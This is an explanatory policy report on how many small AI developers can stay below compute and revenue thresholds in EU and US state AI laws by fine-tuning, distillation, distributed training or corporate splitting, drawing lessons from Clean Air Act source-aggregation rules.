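# Regulating many small AI developers whose combined effect is large

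## Why small AI developers can escape size thresholds

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence mostly apply to developers or models above a certain size, which legislators usually measure by the amount of computation used to train the model. The European Union and California already regulate this way, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Below the threshold, duties are light or absent. But a developer can produce a powerful model without crossing the threshold by adapting a model that someone else trained, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, or sharing a training run among several owners. Each activity then looks small to regulators, although the combined result may be what legislators intended the threshold to cover. Environmental regulators have faced the same problem for about fifty years, because pollution laws also place their strictest duties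 on large sources.

### Training compute and why laws use it

A language model consists mainly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run a great deal of text through the model, split into word fragments called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, a chip's speed, in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

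The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways for developers to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For most large language models, they can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. By the second method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP).

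Legislators like to use training compute partly because it correlates with ability. Prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together, a pattern known as a scaling law. Performance on real tasks also improves, though less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Researchers dispute how good a measure compute is, and the European Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy.

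A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, can also apply earlier than the main alternative, because developers plan and reserve their computing power in advance. That alternative is a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which duties begin whatever the compute used, and it requires a model that someone can test. The Commission expects a provider, the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the market, to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold for the strictest duties, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The estimate may be off by 30%.

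A high threshold also exempts most firms. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at peak, half of it achieved), a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 26,000 chips for three months, which few companies can afford. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers, as of June 2025. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The group above the threshold is growing quickly but remains tiny compared with the number of firms that use or adapt AI models.

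### The thresholds in force

The lower of the two levels in the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, while a model below 10^23 does if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well.

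The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" and requires the provider to evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers can contest the presumption, but they must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, so using little compute does not guarantee that a developer escapes these rules in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

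The American state laws share one definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's SB 53 covers any "frontier model", a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York followed with the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois definition matches New York's almost word for word, including the revenue threshold. Both definitions count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

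| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Revenue test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicator, in guidelines) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption, in the Act) | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
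| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | Above $500 million: also a published safety framework and risk assessments | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | Above $500 million: also a published safety framework and risk assessments | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | Above $500 million: also a safety framework and yearly outside audit, both from January 2028 | January 1, 2027 |

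Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Staying small is therefore a better way to avoid these laws than moving abroad. Under the state laws, a company can stay small by keeping either its model under the compute threshold or its revenue under $500 million. Economists use the term "bunching" for an unusual number of regulated parties sitting just below a threshold.

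### Building a strong model with little compute of one's own

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, usually with far less compute than the original run. Anyone who changes a model made by someone else is a downstream modifier. Suppose a legal software company downloads a base model with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's shortcut, the original run took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company then trains the model on 10 billion tokens of court decisions, which takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/1,500 as much. This is below every threshold in the table, yet the company now has a model with nearly all the abilities of the original and some new ones.

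Whether a developer that modifies an existing model must count the compute used to train the base model depends on the law, and the American wording is open to interpretation. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, opponents of the Illinois bill argued that smaller companies adapting open-source models would typically fall within its definition. Even on that reading, a company with modest revenue would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements.

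Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A start-up might pay for access to a leading model, collect its worked answers to millions of programming problems, and train a small model on them. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of these answers and other text takes about 10^22 FLOP. Training the teacher may have taken more than 10^26, ten thousand times as much. The student can acquire a good part of the teacher's skill at the chosen task without anyone repeating the teacher's training run, though it does not become the teacher's equal. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total.

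Distributed training spreads one training run across hardware in several places or under several owners. Each site typically works through its own share of the data, and the sites combine their parameter updates at intervals. If five firms in five countries jointly trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would be well over the American threshold, but each firm would have supplied only 4 × 10^25. A rule based on the model's total compute would still cover it on paper, but one based on each participant's compute would miss it. An inspector who saw only one site's records would also miss it if they mistook that site's work for a separate, smaller project.

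In distributed training, the full amount of compute goes into the model, and the regulator has to find the pieces and add them up. With fine-tuning and distillation, a developer gets the benefit of a large run while doing only a small one, and the regulator has to decide whether somebody else's compute should count.

### The same kind of threshold in air pollution law

American air pollution permits use a similar threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, a major source of hazardous air pollutants (a list of toxic substances such as benzene) is one that emits, or could emit, 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons a year of several combined. A major source must hold an operating permit and meet stricter emission standards than a minor source, which is below both thresholds. What a source could emit, called its potential to emit, is the most its design and enforceable limits allow. A print shop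 that releases 6 tons of toluene a year on one shift, but could release 18 by running day and night, is a major source unless it accepts an enforceable limit on its hours. Regulators also add up emissions from separate activities before comparing them with a threshold, a step called aggregation. A plant that emits 9 tons of benzene, 9 of toluene and 8 of xylene is a major source because its total exceeds 25 tons, even though each pollutant is under 10. Aggregation also covers neighboring operations under common control, meaning that they have the same decision-maker even if they are formally separate.

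### Splitting, accumulation and independent small actors

Small parts can add up to a large whole in several ways, which raise largely different legal problems. These ways are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same in each.

A single actor may split an activity into parts so that each falls below a legal threshold. This is called structuring, a term from banking law, where depositors break up cash sums to avoid a report. A factory owner facing the 10-ton threshold could build two plants side by side, register each under its own company, and run each at 9 tons of the same solvent. An AI company could do something similar by placing a training run in a subsidiary with little revenue, or by spreading the run over accounts with several cloud providers. The remedy is to establish that one decision-maker controls the parts and compare their sum with the threshold. The state AI laws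 already do some of this when they add the revenue of affiliates.

A large thing can also come about in stages, with nobody hiding anything. The pollution counterpart is the plant enlarged piece by piece: a new boiler one year, a coating line two years later, then a second coating line, each too small to trigger a review by itself. In AI the stages are often the work of different firms. One company fine-tunes a base model to write better software, another trains the result on scientific papers, and another teaches it to operate laboratory equipment. The comparison with the plant is imperfect here, since a plant usually keeps the same owner through its expansions and a model may pass among strangers. A test of common control would miss such a chain entirely. What persists is the model's line of descent, so the remedy is a running total that follows the model from one modifier to the next,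 together with a rule for who takes on the duties once the total crosses the line. (The EU's guidelines instead compare a modification with a third of the original model's compute.)

Small actors can also be entirely independent of each other. Rain washes fertilizer off thousands of farms into the same river, and the combined load can feed algae that use up the oxygen downstream. The farmers have not split their farms to avoid a rule, have no common owner, and are not building anything together. The AI equivalent would be several hundred developers who each release a small model that happens to be good at persuasive writing, and fraudsters who use all of these models. A regulator could add up the effects to see how serious the problem is, but the total would not show that any developer had crossed a threshold. A threshold low enough to cover these developers would cover nearly all developers.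 Regulators need a different remedy, for instance a light duty on all developers, a limit on the total harm that they then divide among its sources, or a duty on a shared supplier, such as the fertilizer maker or the developer of a common base model.

The same technique can raise different problems. Fine-tuning is structuring when a large company routes it through shell firms, and accumulation when strangers improve the same model in turn. When a hundred unrelated firms each tune their own copy for their own customers, it is closer to the farms. An inspector might find the resulting models much alike, because the differences lie in who made the decisions and whether the contributions ended up in one model. A regulator who applied a common-control test to the hundred unrelated firms would find nothing to add together, and a ban on deliberate splitting would not cover them because none of them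 has split anything.

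## Judging whether many small contributions add up to a problem

A regulator who finds hundreds of developers below a threshold still has to determine whether their combined harm is large. Adding up small activities takes staff, paperwork and legal argument, which is worthwhile only if it is. The number of contributors is not enough to judge this, since ten thousand small sources may together do less damage than one large one. Much depends on how harm grows as the number of contributors increases.

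### How harm grows with numbers

Some harms add up, as the fertilizer from farms along a river does. Spam and fraud are similar. If 500 small models each help fraudsters steal $40,000 a year, victims lose $20 million a year, and taking 50 of the models out of use saves about $2 million of that, provided the fraudsters do not switch to the other 450. When harms add up this way, a regulator can start with the contributors that are easiest to reach and reduce the harm in proportion to their share of it.

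Other harms appear only past a tipping point. A lake can absorb phosphorus for years with little visible change and then fill with algae within a few summers. Checking things by hand has a similar limit. Suppose a bank's fraud team can examine 1,000 suspicious payments a day. It can keep up with 900, but at 1,100 the backlog grows by 100 every day and reaches 3,000 after a month. Adding the same 200 payments to a daily flow of 700 would have done no harm. No contributor's share looks dangerous by itself, and a partial rule may not solve the problem, because cutting the flow from 1,500 to 1,200 still leaves the team falling behind. The regulator has to estimate where the tipping point lies, usually before it has been crossed.

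A single bad actor can cause serious harm, for instance by using one model to break into a hospital's network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public and anyone can download and run it. For six Firefox releases, it turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The number of developers still matters for this kind of harm, but only because each one is another chance for something to go wrong.

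One product can cause more than one kind of harm. A cheap voice-cloning model adds to the total lost to fraud, and once enough such models are in use, banks can no longer trust a customer's voice as proof of identity. A regulator who wants to justify rules by the combined effect of small developers therefore has to specify which harm is at issue before counting the models.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 models

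Suppose that 10,000 small developers each release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident within a year. Each developer can truthfully tell a regulator that its model will almost certainly not cause one that year. If the models fail independently, the chance that none causes an incident is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one incident is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

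For comparison, the largest models in Epoch AI's count come from 12 developers. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing such an incident, a hundred times the risk of a small developer, the chance of at least one incident would be only 11%.

However, the small models may not fail independently, because many of them descend from the same base model. In the extreme case, the 1 in 10,000 is the chance that the base model contains a flaw that makes all its descendants fail. The expected number of failures per year is still one, but all 10,000 models fail together in one year out of 10,000, and none fail in the other years. Fixing the base model in time would remove the flaw from every descendant, whereas independent flaws would need 10,000 separate fixes.

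Whether a shared flaw is worse than independent flaws depends on the type of harm. If the harm is additive, the average loss is the same. If there is a tipping point, a shared flaw is worse, because 10,000 failures at once can overwhelm defenses that would easily handle one. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, independent flaws are far worse, with a 63% chance of catastrophe against 0.01% for a shared flaw. Real families of models lie somewhere between fully shared and fully independent flaws. If half of each model's risk comes from the base model and half from its developer's own changes, the chance of at least one incident is about 39%.

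These results depend heavily on the assumed risk per model. If each model has a 1 in a million chance of causing an incident, 10,000 independent models produce a 1% chance of at least one, whereas at 1 in 1,000 an incident is practically certain. The calculation therefore shows that a tiny risk per model does not guarantee a tiny risk overall, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how large the overall risk is.

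The upstream fix is also harder in practice than in theory. A fine-tuned model is a modified copy, so correcting the original does not change copies that people have already downloaded. Each developer has to download the corrected base model and repeat the fine-tuning, and many will not. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the largest website for sharing AI models, reports that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

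### How many derivative models there are

Developers had published 2.96 million models on Hugging Face by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. That is about 2,500 new models a day. A derivative is a model made from an existing one, by fine-tuning or another method.

The most popular starting point is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, another analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Google's models had 82,506. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta's models, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Models from just three companies therefore had about 290,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

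Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the Hugging Face figure. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives and more than 200,000 models with a Qwen tag. A regulator who used "derivative" in a rule without defining it could misjudge the number of models covered by a factor of two.

A count of derivatives also includes many models that add no ability. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep, across 1.86 million Hugging Face models from the parent models that developers had recorded. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, only five were fine-tuned models. The other 13 were quantized versions, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

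New derivatives are increasingly built on one family of models, Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the models other people built on them. It excluded copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer and anything with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. These percentages cover only derivatives of the 1,500 models, and some spam got through the filter in at least one month, but the shift is too large for either to explain.

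This concentration makes a shared flaw more plausible, but the evidence that descendants behave alike is thin. Laufer and colleagues found that models with the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that developers tend to change a base model in similar ways. However, they compared descriptions of the models, such as license, languages and tasks, and did not test how the models behave. Their trees also omit relationships that developers did not record and treat two sizes of Qwen as unrelated families, so the true overlap may well be greater.

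Use is more concentrated than supply. theCUBE Research reports that by August 2026, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads each. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year earlier, 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads. The later count has fewer models above that threshold even though the site had grown by a million models, so the two counts must define or record downloads differently. Even 44,000 models is more than four times the 10,000 in the calculation above.

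Small developers also make up a significant part of this market. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Concentration among developers fell over most of that period but began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen gained share.

### How quickly small developers catch up

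A large number of small models would matter less if they were all far behind the best ones, but the gap is a matter of months. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison of models' skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

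| What the estimate compares with the best closed models | Date | Time behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models that run on one gaming graphics card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, cyber abilities | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
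| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Large companies make the strongest open-weight models, so the estimates for open-weight models of any size do not measure what a small developer can train. A small developer who downloads one of these models starts a few months behind the leaders without having trained anything. That lag depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish their models, and would grow if they stopped.

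The gaming-card estimate is closer to what a small developer can run and modify on cheap equipment, since the card cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI's data include phi-4, a model with about 15 billion parameters that Microsoft released in December 2024. It scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. GPT-4o, one of the leading models when OpenAI released it seven months earlier, had scored 49%. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text that GPT-4o had written, a form of distillation. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

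A regulator can use this delay to prepare, because tests of today's leading models give a fair preview of what thousands of small developers will have within a year or so. For the Firefox attacks, that would mean getting security updates to users faster. For a bank that verifies customers by voice, it would mean replacing the check before cloned voices become common. But the delay is not much use against a harm with no defense, and safeguards that the original developer built into an open-weight model may not last through the delay because users can remove them, as Semafor notes.

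### The one-percent argument and its cost

Small polluters often ask for an exemption, arguing that they cause only a tiny part of the problem. The American law professors Kevin Stack and Michael Vandenbergh analyzed this defense in *The One Percent Problem* (2011). Each polluter may be right about its own share, but a regulator who accepts the argument from everyone may exempt most of the problem. Suppose a bay receives mercury from two smelters, each responsible for 20%, and from 60 workshops, each responsible for 1%. Exempting the workshops would exempt 60% of the mercury, and that pollution would continue even if the regulator shut both smelters.

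In *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (2012), law professor Dave Owen studied a case in which regulators had to judge small harms one at a time. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to destroy habitat that is essential to a protected species. Owen found that the wildlife agencies nevertheless tend to allow projects that each take only a small piece of that habitat. A single road or housing estate seldom looks decisive for a species, so officials can approve many such projects until the habitat is gone, even though no official approved the total loss.

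American courts have given the one-percent defense a mixed reception. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that regulating emissions from new American cars would do too little about climate change to matter. The Supreme Court replied that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that governments usually deal with very large problems step by step. But in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a federal appeals court held that an agency may exempt sources when regulating them would bring "a gain of trivial or no value". One percent of a very large problem may not meet that test. The court added that when regulation would bring benefits but the agency thinks the costs are higher, the agency needs authority from the particular statute to exempt sources.

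The reply to Stack and Vandenbergh is that regulating a source has a minimum cost, however small the source is. The EPA faced this problem when it began to regulate greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act's ordinary thresholds, applied to carbon dioxide, would have covered large numbers of apartment buildings, shops and schools. The agency estimated that the number of sources needing operating permits would have risen from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the yearly cost of administering the permits from $62 million to $21 billion, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014).

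To apply the same calculation to AI, suppose a rule costs each of 10,000 small developers $5,000 a year in paperwork and costs the regulator $1,000 to review each file. The total is $60 million a year. If the developers would otherwise cause an average of one serious incident a year, and the rule prevents a quarter of these incidents, it pays for itself only if the average incident does at least $240 million of damage. The rule would be wasteful against ordinary fraud but could easily be worth its cost against attacks on a power grid.

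The download figures support the exemption more strongly than the pollution examples do. If harm is proportional to use, a regulator could ignore the least downloaded 98.5% of models on Hugging Face and miss less than 1% of the harm. The one-percent argument would then apply to the remaining 44,000 or so models, many of which come from individuals. But downloads are a poor guide to harm that a single actor can cause alone, since an attacker needs to download a model only once.

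### Missing data on harm

The largest gap in the evidence is data on harm. The studies of Hugging Face cover models, downloads and family trees, but not fraud losses, attacks or injuries. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own computers for thousands of customers counts as one download. Automated software, meanwhile, inflates the counts.

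The new laws will not fill the gap, because they require incident reports almost entirely from developers above the compute thresholds. Official records will therefore include very few incidents at small developers, however many occur, so a lack of reports will not be evidence that small developers are safe. Some small developers are known to cause harm, for example with "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, but the rate of harm across hundreds of thousands of models cannot be estimated from a few notorious products.

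Victims also rarely know which model harmed them. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice cannot tell whether the software came from a large company or a student, or which base model it was built on. Without that information, nobody can say whether harm from derivative models traces mostly to a few base models, which a regulator would need to know before relying on an upstream fix.

Testing a sample of models would help with part of this. An inspector could pick derivatives at random from those in regular use and check each for a dangerous ability or a missing safeguard. But rare failures would be hard to rule out. If 1,000 models all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models with no failures. If most descendants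 of a base model inherit a known flaw, though, a few dozen tests would be enough to reveal it.

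## Deciding what counts as one developer or one model

Before a regulator can add up the effects of many developers, the rule has to define what counts as one developer or one model. If the definition is too narrow, a company can escape the rule by registering a subsidiary, but a very broad one makes businesses answerable for the conduct of others whom they cannot direct. American air-quality regulators have revised their own version of this definition several times since the late 1970s.

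### The three-part test for one pollution source

Under the federal definition quoted in North Carolina DEQ's *Stationary Source Determinations*, pollution-emitting activities count as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous (touching) or adjacent properties, and are under common control. Businesses are in the same industrial grouping if their codes in the Standard Industrial Classification, a government catalog of types of business, start with the same two digits. Activities that fail any one condition are separate sources, and the regulator compares each one with the threshold individually.

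Suppose one family owns a paper mill, a cardboard-box factory next door, a furniture factory across the street, and a second paper mill 50 miles away. The first mill and the box factory have the same two-digit code and count as one source. The furniture factory has a different code and the second mill is too far away, so each is a separate source. If the family sold the box factory to a stranger, it would become a separate source too.

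EPA wrote this test in 1980, after losing part of *Alabama Power v. Costle*, the 1979 case mentioned earlier for exempting trivial sources. The agency had previously defined "source" to include any equipment, any operation, and any combination of them. The appeals court limited EPA to the four terms in the statute: building, structure, facility and installation. It agreed that a whole plant could be one source, and suggested grouping activities by considerations such as proximity and ownership. EPA decided that those two conditions alone would still combine businesses that most people regard as separate, so it added the industrial grouping to approximate a "common sense notion of a plant".

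EPA also considered requiring that the activities depend on each other, but rejected the idea. Anne Idsal, then the acting head of EPA's air office, recounts in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (2019) that the agency feared such a test would involve it in "numerous, fine-grained analyses". The 1980 rule also set no maximum distance between activities, though EPA said it did not intend to group activities many miles apart, such as the stations along a pipeline.

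### Physically near or functionally linked

Over the following decades, EPA officials revived the rejected idea case by case. In letters to state agencies, they treated properties as adjacent when the operations on them depended on each other. The Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012) lists many of these letters. EPA counted a brewery and a site six miles away that handled its waste as one source, and did the same for a pump station and production operations 21.5 miles away across a lake. It told Colorado that even 35 to 40 miles between a mine and a plant did not rule out a single source, since a pipeline connected them. But it treated two fuel terminals only 0.9 miles apart as separate sources because they had no functional relationship.

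Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulfide from raw natural gas. It also owned about 100 wells that supplied the plant, and the pipelines between them. The wells were 500 feet to eight miles from the plant, spread across some 43 square miles, and Summit did not own the land in between. The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year of regulated pollutants, including sulfur dioxide. A source that can emit 100 tons a year of any such pollutant needs a federal operating permit, and adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would have put the plant over that threshold.

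EPA decided that the plant and wells were a single source because together they made a single product. Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that "adjacent" has only a physical meaning. They relied on dictionaries and on EPA's own rejection of a functional test in 1980, and ordered the agency to reconsider based on distance alone. Judge Karen Moore dissented, arguing that a functional link can help determine how close the parts must be to count as adjacent, and that the pipelines physically joined them anyway.

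Moore's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since the same equipment would have needed a permit if Summit had been able to put it all in one field. But the majority had a strong practical point. Deciding the status of this one business took nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls, roughly as EPA had predicted in 1980, and a functional test gives accurate results only if someone has the time and money to apply it.

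EPA first tried to follow the ruling only in the states that the Sixth Circuit covers. A different appeals court struck that policy down in 2014 because it conflicted with the agency's own regulations on national uniformity. The agency then wrote a new definition for oil and gas in its *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016). Equipment at different sites is adjacent if the sites are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Source Determination Rule for Oil and Gas Sector* (2016). Under this rule, Summit's plant could again form one source with a well 500 feet away, and one well would be enough to push the total past 100 tons. A well eight miles away would not be part of the source, even if a pipeline connected it to the plant.

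For every other industry, Idsal's 2019 guidance returned to judging adjacency by physical proximity, regardless of functional links. Properties are adjacent if they are nearby or neighboring, with some allowance for a strip of land such as a right of way between them. Idsal again declined to set a distance, and states that run their own approved permit programs may disregard the guidance. When EPA published the draft, the National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) objected that counting facilities separately would turn them into minor sources, which avoid the stricter permits. This is a real drawback of the guidance. In 1981 EPA treated as one source two General Motors operations a mile apart that shared a production line and a dedicated railroad, and a similar pair would now have a good argument for counting as two.

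### Control and influence

The test for common control has narrowed in a similar way. Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant in Pennsylvania that would turn gas from the Keystone Sanitary Landfill into pipeline fuel. By Meadowbrook's account, the two sites touched and shared an industrial code, so whether they counted as one source depended on control. EPA had traditionally weighed whether sites shared staff, management, equipment, byproducts and pollution duties, and whether one business depended on the other. The landfill would normally dispose of its gas through Meadowbrook, and its output would affect how much Meadowbrook processed, which suggested one source. But the two companies had separate staff and management, which suggested two.

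EPA (2018) replaced the list with a narrower test. One business controls another if it can dictate decisions that affect whether air pollution rules apply to the other business or whether that business complies with them. Influence alone is not enough. EPA saw no common control between the landfill and Meadowbrook because the landfill could burn all its gas in its own flares if Meadowbrook closed, and Meadowbrook could buy gas elsewhere and ran its own equipment. Even without shared ownership, a contract that lets one company direct specific activities at another can create control.

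EPA's main reason for narrowing the test was that the old list could produce inconsistent and impractical results, and the Meadowbrook facts supported either answer. The agency also thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for decisions it has no power to make. An official who signs for a source's permit must certify that the whole source complies, and may face criminal liability. A landfill manager cannot honestly certify that for a plant whose equipment and records belong to someone else. The drawback of the narrower test is that companies write their own contracts, and NACAA (2018), the association of state and local air agencies, noted that the test might encourage owners and operators to structure their arrangements around it. EPA warned against using the test to split a source artificially, but it is hard to call a split artificial when the contract really does leave each company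 free to make its own decisions.

These readings still apply. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026, lists both the 2018 letter and the 2019 guidance. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* explains that treating a data center and its power plant as one source can push their combined emissions over the threshold for stricter permits. EPA has discussed one arrangement in which a gas-fired plant of about 500 megawatts would supply only a neighboring data center with a different owner. The environmental law group Earthjustice argues that such a plant is a "support facility." A support facility takes the industrial code of the business it serves, so the argument would satisfy the industrial grouping requirement. It would not establish common control, because under the 2018 letter dependence alone does not amount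 to control.

### Five possible units for AI rules

An AI rule could count developers or models using at least five different units, and each gives a different total. A model's weights are the learned values of its parameters.

| Unit | What a regulator adds together | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All the training that went into one set of weights | Several models that work as one product |
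| Training run | The computation in one stretch of training | Later rounds of training |
| Legal entity | Everything one registered company does | Its sister companies |
| Corporate group | Everything that companies under one controller do | Partners and firms with only a minority stake in common |
| Consortium | The members' joint work | Members' separate work and informal cooperation |

It is unclear where one model ends and another begins, although a model looks like the most natural unit. A developer could train one model to write software, another to read scientific papers and a third to plan long tasks, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP for each, and add a small program that sends each request to the right one. Customers would see a single product built with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although none of the models reaches the American threshold of 10^26. A narrow definition of a training run creates a similar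 gap, because a developer can stop, save the weights and resume from them in a new run. The European Commission's guidelines close part of this gap by treating a model's life as starting with its large initial training run and counting any further training by the same provider as part of the same model.

Legal entities are easy to identify but cheap to create, so they are a weak unit on their own. California therefore adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, counting companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controller. New York's law also combines affiliates' revenue. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue is above the $500 million line if its parent earns $480 million. But California combines only revenue. If two subsidiaries of one company each train a separate model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the group has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the law covers neither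 model. The statute also leaves "control" undefined, so courts may have to work through the same argument about power and influence that EPA did.

For joint work, the EU instead looks for somebody to hold responsible. When a collaboration or consortium develops a model and puts it on the market, the Commission's guidelines treat the coordinator, or in some cases the consortium itself, as the provider. Because shareholdings don't decide this, a university network with no common owner can be one provider in the EU, whereas an affiliate test would count each university separately. The drawback is that the coordinator may have to document and test work that its partners did, which is the same unfairness that worried EPA in the landfill case. A consortium can reduce this problem by giving the coordinator access to records and a right to stop a release. How members of a jointly run training project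 should share liability is a separate question.

### Regulating companies or regulating models

Some scholars would apply the rules to a company and everything it does. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than on each model above some level of compute. The trigger could be, for example, a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

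One argument for this approach is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's capabilities, as developers gain more from techniques other than a single large training run. Another is that many dangers do not come from any one released model. A company might use an unreleased model to run its own research, or let thieves copy its weights, and rules for individual finished products handle such conduct badly. A company-wide rule also removes the incentive to divide work among several models. The developer with three specialized models would gain nothing by keeping each at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because its total spending would be the same.

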